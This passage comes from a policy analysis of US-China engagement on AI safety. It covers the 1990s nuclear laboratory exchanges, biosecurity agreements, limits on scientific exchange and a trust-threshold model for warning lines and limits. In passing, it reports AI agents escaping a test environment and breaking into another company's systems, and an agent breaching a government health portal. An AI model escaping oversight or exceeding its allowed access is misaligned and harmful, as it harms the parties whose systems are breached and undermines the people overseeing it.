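| Safety methods | Detecting unusual behaviour | Better training from human feedback |
| Testing | Whether a model can copy itself to an outside server | Whether a model can help build a biological weapon |

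Even the safer topics reveal some information. If a developer mentions that it has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may guess that its model can now pose that danger.

The row on testing has held up least well. Testers often have to coax an ability out of a model to measure it, so sharing a test for weapons skills can show others how to draw out those skills. Guest and Williams thought tests of whether a model can escape human oversight were safer to share, because it is hard to see how a rival could use such a model as a weapon. But in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. A method for getting a model to escape might also help it break into other systems. The London scientists' advice fits that attack better, since they wanted each leading country to build its own capacity to test for cyberattack skills.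 The two governments could then compare conclusions without exchanging the tests.

Guest and Williams also leave out spying on attendees and don't weigh the leaks against the benefits. The other side usually learns something from a leak. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value AI safety talks for what they reveal about China's progress and weak points. Chinese security officials can presumably see this too.

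### The nuclear laboratories in the 1990s

American and Chinese weapons scientists took larger risks thirty years ago. In July 1994 a State Department official, Robert Einhorn, asked the Energy Department to start exchanges between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), one of the programme's managers, described it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The main Chinese partner was the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. Each side paid its own costs, and a committee from six American agencies reviewed the work.

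The largest project was about guarding nuclear material. China had about 4 tonnes of plutonium and 23 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the end of 1994, enough for some 2,700 weapons, according to an estimate in a Carnegie Endowment study. Outsiders knew little about how China kept track of this material. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated a protected vault at a civilian institute outside Beijing. China supplied the room, the nuclear material and instruments for measuring it without opening the containers. The Americans supplied sensors, an alarm and entry system, and accounting software. This equipment would help prevent theft but would be of little use in designing a bomb.

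Another workshop, in August 1997, showed eighteen Chinese weapons scientists how their American colleagues help decide which nuclear exports to block. China issued new export rules the same week, so the workshop could not have shaped them, but it may have helped the scientists carry them out.

The Chinese side also worried about leaks. In 1996 the Americans proposed recording the shaking from mine blasts in both countries to help test-ban monitors distinguish them from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests refused because the data might reveal the power of its past explosions. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that some years before this proposal, Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, had visited China's test site, picked up rock samples and given them to his old laboratory to analyse.

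### How the exchanges ended

In 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on American nuclear warheads. In its report, the committee judged that Chinese intelligence had concentrated on four national laboratories, including all three in the exchanges. The US government cancelled the exchange programme in the aftermath.

The exchanges are an unlikely source of the main loss, which apparently happened about a decade before the programme began. In a March 1999 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the US government dated the loss to the mid-1980s and admitted that nobody knew how China had got the information. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. The Congressional Research Service (2000) reported that he pleaded guilty in September 2000 to one count of mishandling nuclear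 information, and that the wider inquiry had by then largely moved to missile secrets and the Pentagon.

Contact still carries risks. In April 1999 American intelligence agencies concluded that China had learned from spying, meetings with foreign scientists, open publications and its own research, but they could not say how much each had contributed. Five Chinese visitors to a 1989 physics conference in New Mexico turned out to be leading weapons scientists. Hecker ran Los Alamos for more than a decade, so he is well informed but also has a reputation to protect. He thinks accounts of large-scale theft understate what Chinese scientists could do themselves.

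Ending the exchanges may have prevented later leaks, but nobody can count them. The losses are a little clearer. Prindle reported that the American embassy had called the export workshop its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work, so Washington lost a source of information. Cooperation on guarding nuclear material resumed with civilian agencies, which held another joint demonstration in 2005, but the weapons academy was harder to replace. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang was still asking for laboratory exchanges to resume with less sensitive work. There is no public evidence that any Chinese material went missing in the meantime.

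The hardest case was a request for information about permissive action links, coded devices that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to later American accounts, China made the request in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because an explanation would reveal too much about American warheads. Neither government seems to have published the request, so its date and wording are unclear, and it is hard to tell whether China wanted blueprints or general advice. General advice had a precedent in December 1962, when a Pentagon official described the idea of such locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it. Moscow could then design its own locks. A stolen or misused Chinese warhead would threaten Americans too, so general advice looks like a reasonable answer to Beijing's request.

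### Dangerous biology

Biologists have an easier task in one respect, because sharing rules for laboratory safety rarely helps anyone make a weapon. In July 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a network of national science academies published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. Relations were very poor at the time, and the two governments were quarrelling over the origin of Covid-19. Under the ten principles, scientists should consider possible misuse before they begin a project and before they publish, and institutions should train and supervise them.

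The academies' network endorsed the guidelines, and China promoted them among members of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention's 2022 review conference did not formally adopt them. The guidelines remain voluntary, and there is little public evidence of how many laboratories have changed their practice because of them.

The warning about mirror life was much more specific. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed or right-handed versions, but living things use only one version of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many human, animal and plant defences. They said no one should create such bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the work. The group included Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University and Thomas Inglesby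 of Johns Hopkins, whose centres had worked together on the guidelines. The two might have signed anyway, but the earlier project gave them practice in agreeing on a text.

In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells. Neither the United States nor China appears to have enacted one. Scientists disagree about where research should stop. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against broad limits because mirror molecules may be useful as drugs and a living mirror cell is a long way off.

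The warning about mirror cells was unusually easy to support. Nobody had built one or planned to sell one, so no country had to give up a lead. Screening customers' orders for synthetic DNA, which the London scientists called an immediate priority, would cost existing companies money. Mandatory screening in both countries would therefore be better evidence that scientists' agreements can change what governments do.

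### Limits on scientific exchange

The United States has tried to stop leaks by prosecuting researchers as well as by closing programmes. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022, mainly to catch economic spies. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs, and several of those cases collapsed.

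The effect on other scientists was large. In a survey of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted around the end of the programme, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, but more than 1,400 American-trained scientists of Chinese descent did move from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, about a fifth more than the year before. The programme was meant to keep knowledge in the United States, but it probably led some of these scientists to take their knowledge to China.

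Later restrictions have had narrower aims but still have broad effects. Since April 2025, the National Institutes of Health has barred institutions in China from its controlled databases of sensitive health and genetic information. A law that took effect the same month bars Chinese citizens from the restricted areas of American nuclear weapons laboratories unless the government grants a waiver, so exchanges like those of the 1990s would now need one.

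The 1979 science and technology agreement is still in force, but with a narrower scope. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions, and in December the two governments renewed it for five years, backdated to when it lapsed. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and adds protections for researchers' safety and fair data sharing. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, so the governments would need a separate arrangement for official joint research on AI safety.

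## Which forms of engagement work at which level of understanding

Joint research on AI safety would require Washington and Beijing to know a good deal about each other's laboratories, but they could set up a telephone line while knowing much less. Neither government understands the other well, so it helps to ask how much each must know before a form of engagement is worth trying. Political scientists have studied a general version of this problem since the Cold War, and a short calculation based on their work gives a rough answer.

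### Two pictures of conflict

The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that two governments that only want to be safe can still become enemies, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to guard its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade. If neither side sees that its own weapons look threatening to the other, each treats the other's response as proof of hostility. When American senators asked in 1949 whether the new NATO treaty threatened anyone, Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered with a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them, which implied that any Soviet complaint about the treaty was a sign of guilt.

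This is the spiral model, in which each side's fear increases the other's. In the deterrence model, war comes when an aggressor doubts that anyone will resist. The remedies conflict, since reassurance may calm a frightened state but encourage an aggressive one. Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* contrasts 1914, when threats and insecurity may have led to war, with 1939, when war followed Britain's conciliation of Germany.

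The spiral model and the deterrence model both fit the US-China relationship. China may be building new missile silos because it fears American missile defences or because it is preparing to coerce its neighbours. Pottinger and Gallagher, who call for victory over the Communist Party, assume something close to the deterrence model, while Chinese officials describe a spiral that Washington started. Outsiders know too little about what Chinese leaders believe to choose between the models with much confidence.

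Better understanding would not end every spiral either. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera criticised Jervis for treating different processes as one. In one, a state knows that its defences threaten others but sees no other way to be safe, so nobody has misunderstood anything. In another, leaders wrongly expect threats to make a rival back down. In a third, they overlook a rival's interests, as the United States did in 1950 when its troops advanced towards the Yalu river on China's border. Studying China more closely would help with the third kind, but would do little for two well-informed governments that both want the best AI for their armed forces.

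The two pictures also overlap. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it the punishment. American officials who want to pressure China therefore also need China to believe their promises of restraint. And Jervis noted that even a highly aggressive state has reason to avoid a war neither side wants. Even during the Second World War, neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe. Some forms of engagement may therefore be worthwhile whichever picture is right.

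### How likely must the other side be to reciprocate?

Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, defines trust as one side's estimate of the chance that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Call that chance p. A government deciding whether to cooperate faces four possible outcomes, each with a value to that government:

- R, if both sides cooperate.
- T, if it cheats while the other cooperates.
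- S, if it cooperates while the other cheats.
- P, if both refuse.

If the government cooperates, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S on average. If it refuses, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is at least as good when p(R − T) is no smaller than (1 − p)(P − S), which rearranges to:

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

P − S is what the government loses by cooperating, instead of refusing, with a partner that cheats. R − T is what it gains by cooperating with a partner that also cooperates. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) uses the same threshold with different letters.

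The formula assumes that each government acts as one person, knows what the outcomes are worth to it and cares only about the average result. It also assumes that both choose once, at the same time, so neither can punish the other later, and that being cheated is worse than mutual refusal. Its most questionable assumption is that mutual cooperation is better than cheating a cooperator. A government that would rather cheat a cooperative partner than join it should refuse at any value of p, unless penalties or future dealings change that preference.

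A warning line is one example, with illustrative numbers. If the other side ignores the line or misuses it, the government loses some embarrassing information, so P − S is set at 1. If the other side uses it honestly, both may avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, so R − T is set at 4. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, so the line is worth having even if the other side will probably not reciprocate, as long as the chance that it will is above 20%.

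If a government keeps a limit on AI development that nobody can check while its rival cheats, it may lose its technological lead or a military advantage, so P − S is 6. Mutual restraint is still better than cheating, but by less, because cheating also brings benefits, so R − T is 2. The threshold is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. When p is 0.5, the warning line yields 1.5 more than refusing, on average, and the unchecked limit yields 2 less.

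This may explain part of the gap between what the two presidents announced and what the signatories of the July letter hope for. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that McGuire said at a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the current relationship could support. With these numbers, the conclusion is much the same for any p between 0.20 and 0.75.

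A government can also lower the threshold without trusting its rival more. If inspections would catch cheating early enough to cut the loss from 6 to 2, the threshold for the limit falls from 0.75 to 0.50. Jervis recommended both inspections and dividing a large bargain into small steps. A step one-tenth the size has one-tenth of the loss and one-tenth of the gain, so its threshold stays at 0.75. But small steps still help, because each side sees what the other did before risking more, and because cheating on one step would forfeit the rest.

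### What better understanding changes

Suppose American analysts start with p at 0.5, and Chinese regulators then hold back a popular Chinese model because it failed a safety test. The analysts think a partner who would reciprocate is three times as likely to do this as one who would not. The odds therefore rise from even to 3 to 1, which raises p to 0.75, just enough for the unchecked limit.

Now suppose they can barely interpret what they see. They don't know who ordered the delay, or whether the real reason was safety, censorship or a shortage of chips. They might judge the same event only 1.2 times as likely to come from a reciprocating partner as from one that isn't reciprocating, which would raise p to about 0.55. They would need seven such signs in all to pass 0.75. The signs would also have to be independent, so several Chinese officials repeating one of Xi's phrases would not count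 as separate signs.

Better understanding matters most where it could change a decision. If the evidence had pointed just as strongly the other way, p would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still high enough to justify a warning line, so Washington does not need to settle what Beijing intends before opening one. Good analysts could, however, change the decision on whether to sign the limit. People who want ambitious agreements therefore have even more reason than sceptics to worry about how few Americans have the experience to interpret Chinese politics.

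Governments can also supply the evidence deliberately. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that a gesture that requires sacrifice can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. His main case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted those tanks, so the withdrawal was much better evidence of peaceful intent than a speech about peace.

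To be useful, the gesture must be large enough that a state planning to cheat would not make it, but small enough that a well-meaning state would dare to. Kydd argued that such a size always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at first.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. The researchers secretly made each player "benign" or "hostile" and paired the players at random. Benign players earned most when both cooperated, while hostile ones earned most by cheating a cooperator. Each player knew whether the chance that the partner was benign was a third, a half or two-thirds. Each pair played two rounds, and both players saw what the other had done in the first before playing the second. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second. In the second round, benign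 players earned $1 if both cooperated (R), 67 cents for cheating a cooperator (T), 33 cents if neither cooperated (P) and nothing if they cooperated and were cheated (S). The threshold was therefore 0.50, meaning that cooperating earned them more on average only if the partner was more than 50% likely to cooperate.

Kydd was right about the direction of the effect, since cooperation was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, because many hostile players also cooperated when they had little to lose. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85 per cent of them. If the two types were about equally common, a cooperative move was at most 1.5 times as likely to come from a benign player as from a hostile one at the lowest stakes, and between five and six times as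 likely at the highest. Pairs of benign players ended up cooperating most often when the first stakes were between these extremes.

But gestures did not overcome distrust as easily as Kydd's model predicts. When players started with only a one-third chance that their partner was benign, pairs in which both were benign still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. This is more discouraging because Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. The result may not carry over to political leaders, who have more at stake and more time to think than students playing for a dollar, but who also have domestic critics ready to call any gesture weakness.

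### Matching forms of engagement to understanding

The table lists forms of engagement from those that need the least knowledge of the other side to those that need the most. The judgements about loss are rough.

| Form | What one side must know | Loss if it is wrong | Resistance to a freeze in relations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national rules | What would reduce danger at home | Some cost to its own companies | High, with no meetings to cancel | Some AI rules in each country, uncoordinated |
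| Leaders' statements | That both accept the words | Small, unless officials rely on them | The text lasts, but its influence may fade | Written on nuclear decisions; unwritten on other military AI |
| Warning line | Who answers, and what to report | Embarrassment, or belief in a false message | Uncertain; China has declined calls | Agreed in September, with no published rules |
| Military safety talks | How the other side's crews operate | Small | Low over Taiwan, but talks tend to restart | Working group met in November |
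| Government talks on AI | Who can speak for regulators and companies | Time, or a concession for nothing | Fair while the trade truce holds | No public account of the November round by 3 December |
| Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks | Which topics are safe, and who hears the results | Leaked methods | Fairly high if Beijing allows travel | Active |
| Company contacts | Whether firms keep promises and secrets | Lost trade secrets | Low during disputes over copying | Pledges unevenly kept |
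| Scientific exchange | Which knowledge is dangerous, and who the visitors are | A leak that nobody can undo | Tends to shrink gradually | Official agreement excludes AI |
| Verified treaty | What to count, and how to inspect it | Exposed secrets, or undetected cheating | Inspections can stop before the treaty ends | None between the two on nuclear weapons or AI development |
| Unverified limit | What the other side does when unobserved | A lost lead or military advantage | Low, since either can quietly stop complying | None on AI development |

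Parallel rules work even with almost no mutual understanding, because their benefit to each country depends little on what the other does. If the United States made its companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, Americans would be somewhat safer even if China did nothing. This reasoning does not apply to a rule that slows a country's own AI laboratories, because its rival could use the delay to catch up.

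Leaders' statements also require little knowledge, but others learn little from them. Xi could have called for human control of AI whether he wanted limits on frontier models or only tighter supervision of chatbots.

A warning line is the most useful of the forms of engagement that work even with little understanding. The danger it addresses is no longer confined to American companies. VOA reported that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. The line's value depends on whether China would answer in a crisis. If it answered only half the time, the gain in the earlier example would fall from 4 to 2 and the threshold would rise to 0.33. That is still fairly low, but past suspensions suggest that Beijing is most likely to stop answering when Washington most needs a reply.

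Talks mainly improve understanding. A delegation that includes Chinese regulators can show Americans who has the authority to stop a release, which would be hard to learn from a published framework. Unofficial talks can do this with less publicity, provided the participants choose their subjects well. The topics Guest and Williams suggest include ways to stop AI systems from seeking too much influence and joint bodies, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to limit the spread of dangerous AI. Scientific exchange can teach more, as the visits between nuclear laboratories did. But a government needs some understanding first, because it can't take back what its scientists have explained.

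Both kinds of limit belong late in the sequence. Verification lets a government rely on instruments instead of trusting its rival, but negotiators still have to know which computers, models or warheads to count, and whether their counterparts can make their own army and companies comply.

A sceptical American official might put p at 0.3. With the earlier numbers, that is high enough to justify a warning line but well below what the unchecked limit requires. Suppose China then used the line to report an accident by one of its own companies that the United States had not noticed. Because the report would embarrass Beijing, the official might judge that a reciprocating partner would be three times as likely to make it as a non-reciprocating one. One report would then raise p to about 0.56, and a second, independent one would raise it to about 0.79. Chinese officials are making the same calculation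 about the United States, so Washington would have to be willing to make similar reports.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The two governments may value the outcomes differently. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Chinese delegation at Geneva in 2024 dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. A government that thinks the danger is fanciful will see little gain in a warning line. If R − T were only 1 for Beijing, its threshold would rise from 0.20 to 0.50, and it might refuse even if it trusted Washington moderately. Americans also disagree with one another. Amodei fears a catastrophe within a year and would highly value mutual restraint, while Dodge and Hochberg think that winning matters more. If they are right, a limit would not be worth signing even with better knowledge of Beijing.

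A strong fear of breakdown can also weaken a country's bargaining position. Jervis observed that when both sides badly want to keep cooperating, the one that can credibly threaten to walk away can demand more. Charles de Gaulle did this in the 1960s by threatening to break up the Common Market unless his partners gave way. If an American president kept telling Beijing how much he needed the incident channel, Beijing might soon ask for better chips in return.

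Governments aren't single actors, either. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet officer on the island shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. A Chinese leader might sincerely intend to send warnings and still fail. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that he means it, a 70 per cent chance that a company tells its regulator, and an 80 per cent chance that the regulator passes the news on. Then the chance that Washington gets a warning is about 50 per cent. Outsiders who study only the leader's intentions would overestimate p and miss the easiest way to raise it, a better reporting rule inside China.

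In Acharya and Ramsay's model, each country has slightly imprecise information about whether it would gain by attacking first. Both can be certain that cooperation makes sense, and certain that the other knows it, yet neither cooperates because doubt remains at some further level of "they know that we know." Talking beforehand often does not help, since a country loses nothing by giving false assurances. In their simplest examples, though, cooperation fails this way only when the threshold is above 0.50. An unchecked limit at 0.75 is in that range, but a warning line at 0.20 is not.

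A low-stakes step can also create false confidence. Many hostile players in the experiment cooperated while little was at stake, presumably hoping to cheat their partners when the stakes were higher. A year of prompt replies to test messages would show that China's duty desk works, but a government planning to cheat on a limit would answer test messages too. Suppose American officials treat those replies as three times as likely from a reciprocating partner as from a hostile one, when the true ratio is 1.1. They would believe that p had risen from 0.5 to 0.75, when it was about 0.52. If they then signed the unchecked limit, they could expect to end up about 1.8 worse off than if they had refused, which is nearly the whole value of mutual restraint in the example. They would be less likely to make this mistake if they decided how much a prompt reply should count before a friendly year could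 bias their judgment.
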